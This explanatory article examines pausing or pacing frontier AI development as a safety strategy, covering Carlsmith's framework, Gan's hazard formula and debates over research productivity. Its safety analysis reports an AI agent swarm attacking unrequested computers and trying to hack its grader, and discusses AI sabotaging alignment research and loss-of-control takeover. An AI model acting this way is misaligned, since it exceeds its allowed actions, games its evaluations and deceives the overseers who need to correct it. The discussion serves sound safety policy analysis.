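# The role of pausing or slowing AI development in theories of change for AI safety

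## What do people mean by pausing or slowing AI, and what is it meant to achieve?

A pause in AI development means that developers stop advancing the capabilities of the strongest AI systems, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Pacing, the term most supporters of a slowdown had adopted by 2026, means advancing those capabilities more slowly. People who propose either one for safety reasons generally believe that companies are learning to build powerful systems faster than anyone is learning to control them. The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and usually don't restrict smaller and older systems.

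A theory of change is an account of how an action should lead, step by step, to a stated goal. For a delay in AI development, it explains how the delay would make people safer. Suppose a railway company closes a tunnel after an inspector finds cracks in the lining. The closure keeps passengers away from the cracks while engineers repair the lining, and the trains run again after the inspector checks the work. Without the repairs, the theory fails because the cracks will still be there when the line reopens. The closure also creates a risk, since some passengers will drive instead, and driving is more dangerous than taking the train.

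Delaying AI helps only if research on controlling AI, government rules, or public understanding of what is coming advances while capabilities are held back. Whether a delay allows that depends on what drives progress in each area. A legislature needs months to pass a law however capable the latest models are, so legislation depends largely on calendar time. Researchers cannot observe a kind of deception that no existing model can carry out, so part of their work has to wait for more capable models. Other work speeds up when someone adds staff or computers. A pause provides calendar time but no new capabilities to study, and it adds effort only if somebody moves people and computers onto the problem.

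### Loss of control and the worry about speed

Most supporters of delay fear that humans will lose control of AI. AI systems would pursue goals that their developers never intended, and people could no longer correct them or shut them down. At worst, humanity would die out or permanently lose its say over the future. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as further risks. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, and one of his two main reasons for slowing down is an incident at its competitor OpenAI. A swarm of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The attack injured no one and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition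 could take over the entire internet, though the incident is evidence only for the disposition and the scale is his forecast.

His other reason, and the one that made speed the central worry of 2026, is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Amodei explains that it comes in degrees, in a passage that Eli Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. For years companies have had models write data-filtering code or speed up the arithmetic on their chips. In the most extreme case, a model would build its successor, and that successor the next one, with no human taking part or understanding the result. Amodei writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. If each generation of models shortens the work on the next, capabilities grow faster and faster, while testing, lawmaking and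 much of the research on control still move at human speed. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), critics called the two companies' warnings fear-mongering, or a calculated attempt to win over investors before their stock market debuts.

### Carlsmith's three factors

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, offers a simple model that shows where delay fits in. Every AI developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or put to use so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or use safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, and Carlsmith names three factors that decide whether this succeeds:

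- Safety progress extends the range. It includes better ways of shaping what an AI system is motivated to do, of limiting what a misbehaving system could do, and of hardening the rest of the world against it.
- Risk evaluation locates the frontier and the edge of the range. Its tools are tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts, and safety cases, meaning structured arguments, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough to build or use.
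- Capability restraint holds development back, or steers it elsewhere, when the next step would leave the range. Carlsmith uses the term for any pause, slowdown or steering of AI development for the sake of safety.

He compares all this to exploring a dark cave, parts of which contain a toxic slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight for finding it. They also need the discipline to stand still until the way ahead is clear.

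Restraint does not by itself make AI systems safer, so people usually value it for supporting the other two factors, safety progress and risk evaluation. It gives researchers time to extend the safety range and evaluators time to find its limits. "Safety progress takes time," Carlsmith writes in a later essay, and he adds that this will remain true even if AI systems come to do most of the research. Restraint also depends on risk evaluation, because a developer that cannot measure danger does not know when to stop or when it can safely continue.

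Restraint is enough on its own only for someone willing to give up superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Carlsmith calls that outcome "costly non-failure", in which people keep control but forgo some of the main benefits. He also notes that his model greatly simplifies the problem, since it treats capability as a single scale and, in its basic form, covers only one developer. With several developers, caution at one company does not restrain the others, and each has a reason to take more risk for fear of falling behind.

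### The range of measures

A fixed pause lasts for a set time, whatever happens in the meantime. Signatories of a well-known open letter asked for a six-month pause in March 2023. Hardly anyone defends this simple version. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a debate held later that year, notes that the organisers could not find anyone to argue for it, though many participants had signed the letter. A government could enforce a fixed pause fairly simply. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training new ones. Companies could still stockpile training data, and engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run. AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and drafts policy, regards such a pause as a stopgap until more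 precise rules are ready.

A conditional pause begins or ends when something specific happens. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, would start a pause when a test reveals dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that companies should pause development if they find "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but that phrase doesn't specify the threshold, which is the hard part. Anthropic has instead set a condition for ending a delay. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), it has postponed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, and will wait longer if it has not met its safety standards by then. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related projects, so safety work gains staff as well as time. But the delay applies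 to one training run while Anthropic's other research continues, so it falls well short of a full pause.

Pacing allows capabilities to keep rising. Amodei says it does not mean halting training or technical progress; companies would take the time they need to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. One way to impose it is to ration computing power. AI Futures Project suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on published safety research, which leaves about 5% for improving capabilities.

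OpenAI has proposed something between pacing and a conditional pause. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

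Some critics think slowing down is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 will not save the passengers and that the driver has to stop. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. The two disagree partly about risk evaluation, since slowing down helps if developers can recognize a danger in time to stop.

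A waiting period is a set time during which a developer may not use a new model to help build its successors. It directly targets recursive self-improvement while still letting the developer sell the model to the public. Amodei suggests that the law should start with 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will voluntarily try 14 days. AI Futures Project has floated a much stricter version, in which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. The group notes that this rule is politically attractive because it constrains developers most if self-improvement turns out to be fast, so people who expect it to be slow give up little by agreeing.

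The most restrictive proposal is a ban with no end date. It appeals to people who expect advanced AI to deceive regulators or to be dangerous even to test. Carlsmith considers the strictest versions incomplete because they forbid everything risky without saying how alignment research (work on making AI pursue intended goals) would continue or what evidence would allow development to resume.

A developer that is ahead of its closest rival can also act alone. It can slow down, work on safety, and resume before anyone overtakes it, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." This needs nobody's permission, but it can last only as long as the lead does. A company that slows down further drops out of the race, and the risk from those still in it remains. This limit has led to interest in collective measures. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports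 that by July 2026 AI developers were coming to agree that they might soon need a slowdown and that no company could risk slowing down alone.

### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months.
- July 2026: more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported.
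- September 2026: Amodei called for pacing in an essay with a three-step plan that runs from outside evaluators inside each company to coordination between governments.
- Early December 2026: Anthropic's next training run is on hold, OpenAI is asking for shared limits after a training delay of its own in September, and both companies, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, acknowledge that slowing down costs them competitively.

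Amodei did not think a pause made sense in 2023, because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Slowing down to study their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His argument that safety research advances with AI capability is a strong one against an early pause meant to allow time for research, but a much weaker one against a pause meant to allow time for legislation, since lawmakers do not need advanced models to experiment on.

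### Bridge, lever or distraction

One purpose of a delay is to hold AI capabilities back until something else is ready, such as a treaty, better alignment methods or AI systems that can do alignment research. Carlsmith calls a global pause a "waystation" in this sense, and anyone who achieves one still needs a plan for what comes next.

A delay, or the campaign for one, can serve as a lever by pushing voters, companies or rival governments to take the risk seriously and act on it. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating an international slowdown.

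People who call pausing a distraction think a worthwhile delay is unlikely to happen or to last. They think the money, talent and political goodwill used to pursue one would reduce risk more if they went into technical safety research or more modest rules.

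## When does a delay reduce risk and when does it only postpone it?

A delay reduces the risk from an AI system only if someone uses the time to make the system safer. Suppose a company is about to build a system that has a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe, and a government makes the company wait a year. If the company then builds the same system with the same methods, the chance is still one in five. People get an extra year before the danger arrives, but they also wait a year longer for the benefits.

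During a delay, people keep using the models that companies have already released, and the world remains exposed to other threats, such as engineered pandemics, that a safe and very capable AI might help prevent. The delay therefore adds some risk while it lasts, though it may reduce risk afterwards. Total risk falls only if the later reduction is larger than the added risk.

### The order in which technologies arrive

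Philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* argues that nobody can reliably prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast different technologies develop and in what order they arrive. Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. He called this differential technological development. According to EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered it as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

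Suppose engineered viruses will become easy to make in 2035 and a vaccine against all of them will arrive in 2038, leaving the world unprotected for three years. If governments slow all of biology by a year, the dates become 2036 and 2039, and the gap is still three years. If they slow only the engineering of viruses by three years, or bring the vaccine forward to 2035, the gap disappears.

Both technologies arrive in every version of the example, but the number of unprotected years differs. This is a reply to the common objection that steering technology is futile because people will eventually build anything feasible. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, mentions this objection.

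In AI, the dangerous technology is a more capable model, and the protective technologies include better alignment methods and better tests. The two are harder to separate than viruses and vaccines because the same companies develop both, largely on the same chips. If a government switched off the chips, much of the safety research would stop too, and the gap between the two would stay about the same. A delay changes which arrives first only if it slows capabilities more than it slows protection.

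### State risk and step risk

The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how much a delay to AI would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The model uses the distinction between state risk and step risk from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. State risk builds up for as long as people stay in a given situation. For example, a company runs this risk every month it operates a model that might act against its developers' intentions, and doubling the number of months roughly doubles the risk. Step risk comes from moving to a more capable system, however long the move takes. A company incurs it when it trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

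During a pause, state risk continues, but step risk stops until developers resume taking steps. During a slowdown, developers take the same steps over more months, which leaves the total step risk unchanged and increases the state risk. For example, if ten steps each carry a 1 percent risk and the models in use carry a risk of half a percent a month, the risks add up to about 15 percent when each step takes one month and about 20 percent when each takes two. Slowing down increases the total risk in this example because nobody learns anything in the additional months.

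### Gan's formula for the hazard

The missing element is safety knowledge, the accumulated methods that make present and later models less dangerous. Gan combines it with the two kinds of risk in a formula for the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control over AI), given that it has not happened yet.

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

- F is the capability of the strongest model, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can do all of software engineering without people. At 1, it outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.
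- h(F) is the state risk, meaning the hazard per month of operating a model with capability F before any safety knowledge reduces it.
- k(F) is the step risk per unit of capability gained, again without protection. Speed is the number of units gained per month, so multiplying the two gives a hazard per month.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The factor e^(−S) is the share of the hazard that remains. At S = 0 all of it remains, and each increase of 0.69 in S cuts it in half.

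Gan calculates the risk over a period by adding up the hazard for each month. If the sum is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). This is lower than H because a later month's hazard matters only if no catastrophe has already happened. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent.

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that going from 0 to 1 on the capability scale takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to an H of 1.386. Gan models capability as rising slowly for a year and then very fast, largely because of recursive self-improvement. In this model, the last three months account for half of the capability scale and three quarters of the danger.

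The main version of the model makes two simplifying assumptions, both of which Gan relaxes in other versions. The first is that knowledge researchers gain from an early AI model protects equally well against a much stronger one, which favours delay. The second is that the danger ends when capability reaches 1, for instance because an AI that is still under control at that point can help to align its successors. This counts against delays near the top of the scale, because it leaves out the protection that the added knowledge would give after that point.

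### Is another month of waiting worth it?

The formula gives a simple test. Suppose a developer pauses development for one month but continues safety research, then resumes exactly the path it would otherwise have followed.

During that month the speed is zero, so step risk disappears from the formula. What remains is the state risk of the current model, reduced by existing safety knowledge. Gan calls this w, the cost of waiting. Meanwhile S grows by some amount m. From then on every later hazard is smaller by the factor e^(−m), which for small m means that it shrinks by a fraction of about m. If A is the sum of all the hazard still ahead, the month of research therefore removes about m × A. Waiting another month reduces total risk if

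m × A > w

A month's delay reduces risk if the growth of safety knowledge in that month (m) times the hazard still ahead (A) exceeds the hazard incurred while waiting (w). At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so the delay removes about 0.119 of hazard and adds about 0.002. It is well worth taking because almost all of the danger lies ahead and the current model is comparatively safe.

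A 12-month pause at the start works the same way. Safety knowledge grows by 12 × 0.086, or about 1.03, so the hazard after the pause is multiplied by e^(−1.03), or 0.356. This lowers H from 1.386 to 0.493. The year of waiting adds 0.018, for a total of about 0.51, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 40 percent.

AI Futures Project had judged that the risk would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats those rules as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce that result. Each month of research, at the usual level of effort, would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The calculation shows what someone who expects a pause to work this well must believe about research. It is not evidence that a one-year pause would cut the risk nearly in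 half, because Gan started from the 40 percent figure.

If research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75 percent, the same calculation gives a 57 percent risk after the pause. At a quarter of the productivity, it gives 67 percent. If research produced nothing, m would be zero and the pause would only add exposure of 12 × 0.00235, or about 0.03, raising the risk from 75 to just under 76 percent. The increase is small because the first model on the scale is not very dangerous. Near the top of the scale, a one-month pause would add a hazard of about 0.6, equivalent to a 45 percent chance of catastrophe, so the timing of a pause matters a lot.

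Gan counts only the danger from AI. McAleese (2022) also counts other threats, such as synthetic biology, that superintelligence might be able to remove. Delaying superintelligence prolongs these threats, so the test should include them as a reason against delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes that a delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks combined, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

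With Gan's numbers, the other threats hardly matter. A risk of half a percent a year from them is about 0.0004 a month, far less than the 0.119 that a month of research removes. But if the total risk from AI is 5 percent and research is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, a month of research removes only about 0.0004, roughly what the other threats add. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore accept the same test and still disagree about whether to wait.

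### Progress that depends on time, capability or effort

Everything so far depends on m, the amount of safety knowledge that a month of waiting adds. The value of m depends on what makes safety knowledge grow.

Researchers need calendar time to learn some things, as lawmakers need it to pass laws. For example, researchers learn by watching how people use a released model over several months, and they can keep doing this during a pause.

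More staff and computing power speed up the rest. In Gan's scenario, half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated computing power. The other half speeds up with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety research, which is normally 5 percent. If a company moved all of its computing power to safety, the share would be 20 times as large, but learning would be only 2.74 times as fast, so in this version money and chips cannot easily replace time.

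A third possibility is that safety knowledge advances only with AI capability, because older models do not show the behaviour that researchers need to study. S then depends only on F, so it is the same at a given capability whether developers took six months or six years to get there. S does not grow during a pause, so m is zero and the test fails. Under Gan's formula, slowing down in this case leaves step risk unchanged and exposes people to the state risk of each model for longer.

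If safety researchers learn nothing while capability stands still, waiting does not benefit their research. A weaker claim is that more capable models make each month of safety research more productive. Under this claim, researchers still learn during a pause, and they learn more if the available models are good. Gan tests a version in which a month of research at the top of the capability scale is three times as productive as a month at the bottom. In that version, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, still lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 60 percentage points, almost exactly as much as when productivity stays constant. Amodei's comparison of research on early models to experiments on bacteria supports the weaker claim for today's models and the stronger one for the models of 2023.

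Knowledge can also become less useful as models improve. If only half of it still applies after capability rises from 0 to 1, the same pause lowers the probability by 44 points instead of 60. A delay can therefore fail even when researchers learn quickly, if what they learn does not apply to later models.

Gan compares six rules in the main scenario, five of which delay at least some level of capability by about a year. The table shows how many percentage points each rule adds to or subtracts from the 75 percent probability at full speed. The second column uses Gan's assumed research productivity, and the third assumes that research produces nothing. A cap on the monthly hazard has no number in the third column because, without safety knowledge, the strongest models would exceed the cap as soon as anyone ran them.

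| Rule | Productive research | Research that produces nothing |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25% of computing power for safety, about 8% for capabilities | −58.6 | +5.4 |
| 12-month pause, freed computing power goes to safety | −54.8 | −4.9 |
| 12-month pause, all computing power serves customers | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Cap on the monthly hazard, about 1.6% per company | −10.5 | impossible to keep |
| Only models at least 21 months old may help with AI research | −6.8 | +16.8 |
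| More computing power for safety, taken from customers, with no delay | −29.1 | 0 |

The two pauses are equally long, but the one that moves computing power to safety removes more than four times as much risk as the other, which resembles the fixed pause that AI Futures Project proposed as a stopgap. The option in the last row involves no delay and still removes 29 points of risk, so a large part of the benefit in this scenario comes from effort and does not require anyone to slow down. If the safety research turns out to be worthless, this option does not increase the risk, but cutting back capability research or restricting it to old models does.

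In the third column both pauses still reduce risk slightly. This seems to contradict the earlier calculation, but Gan now lets computing power keep growing during the pause, doubling every six months. When the developer resumes, it has more chips and so spends less time at each of the dangerous later levels. For a 12-month pause at the very start, waiting adds 0.028 to H and the faster progress afterwards removes 0.201. This assumes that a fast step is no riskier than a slow one. People who worry about an overhang, the inputs that pile up during a pause and allow a fast jump afterwards, believe that fast steps are riskier.

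### Promising a limit on risk and a limit on delay

A regulator might want to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and also keep the delay short enough that no rival catches up. AI Futures Project gives a cap of 1 percent risk per company per month as an example, and it thinks the closest rival would catch up roughly a year after the leading developers stopped. Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee both limits without knowing how productive safety research will be.

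Gan sets the ceiling at 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The deadline is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than at full speed. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model carries a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge has to halve that hazard about 5.8 times.
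2. If all computing power goes to safety research and research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months. Reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The developer has 30 months, the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows.
4. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, nobody can keep both promises, whatever rules they choose.

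Productivity above 0.57 does not guarantee success, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan therefore looks for a workable policy. In it, the developer devotes all its computing power to safety research for 12 months, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the developer needs only an eighth of the total for capability research, instead of the original half, and puts the rest into safety. Under this policy, the developer keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Gan's results do not show whether it could keep both if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

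At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers receive no service for 30 months and so lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. A regulator would need far better evidence than now exists to impose that on a company, and the company would need some other income. If the regulator can be sure that research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version reduces customers' loss to 4.1 percent, although it also leaves an 8 percent risk if research is only that productive.

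A ceiling on monthly risk limits total risk less than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.049 a month for 30 months, the total risk would be about 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The policy's total risk is 8 percent because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the period.

A ceiling can even increase the total risk. If safety research is weak, a developer has to go very slowly to stay below the ceiling, and a small hazard over many months can add up to more than a large hazard over a few. If safety research were a quarter as productive as assumed, the developer would delay for 52 months and face a probability of catastrophe 20 percentage points higher than at full speed. This assumes the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent. If Gan instead lets weaker research raise the full-speed risk too, the increase almost disappears. In both cases, the developer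 misses the one-year deadline by a wide margin.

All these figures come from judgments, not measurements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent, the 40 percent, the number of companies and the year a rival would need. Gan chose most of the remaining parameters for illustration. Others put the risk much lower, and Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. A lower risk at full speed would not change the 0.57 or the 0.69, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If going from 0 to 1 took 36 months at full speed, the two figures would be 0.50 and 0.59. The productivity of safety research matters most, and nobody has measured it in units of hazard.

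### How faster growth could lower total risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses a model of economic growth to argue the opposite, that concern for humanity's long-term survival is usually a reason to speed up technological progress.

Their simplest version contains only state risk. Each level of technology carries a hazard, and civilization passes through every level once. The total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time at every level and so lowers the total, even if the hazard rises in the short run because a more dangerous level arrives earlier. Catastrophe is certain at any speed if the hazard never falls towards zero. It is also certain if progress stops for good, since any constant hazard eventually leads to disaster. They imagine a shock that returns the world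 to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a government that can give up some consumption in exchange for safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their future more, so they accept larger sacrifices to protect it. The hazard first rises with technology and later falls, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner. In one simulation, the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. In a revised version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

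Gan uses the same accounting and agrees that slowing down adds risk when safety research has no effect. The two models differ mainly in what makes the world safer. In the growth model, protection comes with technology and wealth, so a slowdown delays it too, whereas in Gan's model researchers add to safety knowledge every month even if capability stands still.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that their result reverses if protection advances with calendar time. Suppose the hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time, regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is 2, and civilization survives with a probability of about 14 percent. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the hazard falls so slowly that its total is infinite, and survival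 is impossible.

They also drop the assumption that all risk is state risk. If doubling the speed of progress doubles the monthly hazard, as Gan assumes for step risk, speed makes no difference to the total hazard. If doubling the speed quadruples the monthly hazard, a developer that goes half as fast faces a quarter of the monthly hazard for twice as long. This halves the total hazard, so slowing down reduces risk even without progress in safety. The hazard could rise this steeply with speed if people can properly oversee one risky project but not two at once. When all risk comes from the steps, the safest choice is to stop forever, because nobody then takes the remaining steps.

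Their argument is about slowing technology in general. They accept that holding back one dangerous technology while supporting protective ones may lower risk more than changing the speed of everything, which is Bostrom's point about the order in which technologies arrive. A pause limited to frontier models fits that exception better than it fits their main result, but it fits less well if it lasts long enough to slow research on vaccines, cybersecurity and other protections that increasingly rely on AI.

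The wealth argument also depends on a government that weighs safety against consumption sensibly and adjusts its policy as soon as technology changes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their conclusion, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by conventional economic standards. If laws lag behind technology by years, faster progress means people spend more of the dangerous period without them.

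## Does safety research make good use of extra time?

A delay in which researchers learn nothing adds risk, so the case for delaying AI depends heavily on what they would do with the extra time. Amodei recalls that this question always came up when people proposed a pause in 2023. He thinks they had no good answer, because the models of that time were too primitive for researchers to learn much from.

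By 2026 researchers had plenty to study in existing models. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong if companies don't. For example, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. Engineers can look for the part of the training that encouraged this, change it, train the agents again and check whether they still attack. This work requires time and computing power, but not a more capable model.

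### Does alignment research stall without stronger models?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would damage alignment research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they test it, correct what goes wrong and test it again. Belrose thought a pause would break this loop by restricting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well. She did not count "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into producing harmful text, as alignment failures, since even a well-meaning assistant can be tricked.

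Belrose cited as evidence the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general AI to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and ran toy experiments, and she thought very little of this helped. She noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the leading theoretical group of the period, had admitted failure, and she predicted that a pause would bring another unproductive stretch. She also said that the alignment methods that did work, such as training models on human ratings of their answers, arguably improved capabilities too. If alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, researchers may not be able to advance one while governments hold back the other.

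One weakness of the comparison with the years before 2020 is that researchers then had no capable models, whereas during a pause they would keep the existing ones. They could train a model of the same capability by a different method and measure whether it lies less often. They would lose only the chance to discover new kinds of failure in stronger models. That loss matters less if researchers can still learn a lot from existing models, but Belrose thought they had little left to learn from GPT-4.

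Later experience supports her view about 2023 but not about 2026. The failures that worry Amodei most, such as agents trying to hack the program that graded them, appeared only after models had learned to carry out long tasks. If developers had stopped at GPT-4, researchers would probably still be speculating about these failures. Now they can study them directly, and Amodei reports similar but milder incidents across the industry, so researchers have enough to study.

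Her argument does apply to a badly designed pause. If a government made companies use every chip to serve customers, as one stopgap proposal would, researchers could observe existing models but not retrain them, which would break the loop.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that studying current models will be enough. In a June 2026 podcast interview with Reed, he said he expects a "phase shift" when models become more capable than the people supervising them, and that all the existing evidence comes from models below that point. Around 2018, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew, but Irving was already less sure.

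Irving's example comes from Sparrow, a chatbot he helped build at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it did this fairly well. Then they taught it to write poetry, and its good behaviour did not carry over to the new skill. It still answered questions politely, but it would readily write appallingly racist poems.

This argument turns Amodei's comparison with bacteria against his optimism. If the models of 2023 were too primitive to help researchers understand those of 2026, the models of 2026 may be too primitive to help them understand superintelligence. But waiting for more advanced models to study is dangerous. Irving points out that a developer who trains a disappointingly weak model notices and tries again, while a serious alignment failure in a superhuman model may be irreversible. He therefore wants to slow down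 now and put more effort into research that doesn't rely on stronger models.

### Work that needs time, computing power or stronger models

Some safety work takes a fixed amount of time no matter how much anyone spends on it. A company that wants to know how its agents behave after six months of work inside a bank has to leave them there for six months. New researchers need supervised practice before they can run a project. Outside evaluators who join an AI company have to learn its systems, report a problem, see how managers respond and adjust their procedures. They will probably have to do this several times before the arrangement works well. A pause helps with all of this even if nobody assigns more chips to safety.

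Other safety research depends mostly on computing power. Researchers who suspect that one training step makes a model dishonest would ideally train many versions, each with a different change, and test them all at length. With few chips, they have to train and test one version at a time. A pause speeds up this work only if their company gives them the chips no longer needed for capability research.

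Adding staff has limits too. Irving thinks AI companies already employ so many safety researchers that each additional one contributes less, and he advises many of these researchers to move to governments or independent nonprofits. If he is right, a company that moves a hundred people to safety research during a delay still gains something, but less than a hundred times what its first safety researcher contributed.

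The safety research that is hardest to do during a pause is about behaviour that no existing model can produce. For example, nobody can directly test whether people can supervise an AI that outthinks them in every field. Irving's nonprofit, Resolution, looks for substitutes for such tests, using mathematical models and scaled-down experiments that imitate the problems expected above human level. One such experiment could have a small model supervise a larger one, as people would supervise an AI more capable than themselves.

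Resolution may aim for less than a complete proof of safety. A proof that some family of training methods must fail would help, because companies could abandon those methods before relying on them. But the substitutes for superhuman models might lack the feature that makes those models dangerous. The theoretical work of the 2010s also shows how long researchers can continue in an unproductive direction without experiments to correct them.

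Even a short pause can be useful without any new discoveries. Companies in a race tend to reject a safer method if it makes their models much slower. Irving suggests that during a pause of a few months, they could use methods that are two to ten times slower.

### How AI researchers change the value of a month

Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow" to solve a hard version of the alignment problem without a very long delay. He puts much of his hope in automated alignment research, which AI systems do largely themselves. If AI made the research ten times as fast, six months of it would yield as much as five years at the old speed.

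People still have to check the results, and that part speeds up less. Imagine a project that takes a human team 100 days, including 10 days of checks that people must do themselves:

- With an AI that does the other 90 days of work 20 times as fast, the project takes 14.5 days, so it runs about seven times as fast as before.
- With a newer AI that works 40 times as fast, it takes 12.25 days, which is only a little better.
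- If the team trusts the newer AI less and spends 20 days on checks, it takes 22.25 days, longer than with the older AI.

Safety research done by AI needs to be checked because an AI with goals of its own has a reason to sabotage research that would reveal or correct them. It could recommend a flawed training method and present convincing evidence for it. Even an AI with good intentions could make a mistake that no person can find. The best assistant during a pause may therefore be an older model that researchers understand. Managers would have to choose between speed and trust, and a year of good choices could yield more than several years of poor ones.

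This plan is somewhat circular, because people need an AI they can trust in order to learn how to make stronger AIs trustworthy. Carlsmith thinks it can still work if they begin with systems that are safe enough to supervise and capable enough to help. He notes that researchers would need access to sufficiently capable models and enough computing power to run them, so the rules of a pause would have to allow both.

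The same AI systems can also speed up capability research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher," but adds that this is no reason to pursue rapid self-improvement as a goal. OpenAI intends to use such a system for both purposes and hopes to have one by March 2028. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist called at the same time for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, safety research does not get ahead, but it can during a pause if developers put the AI researchers to work on alignment.

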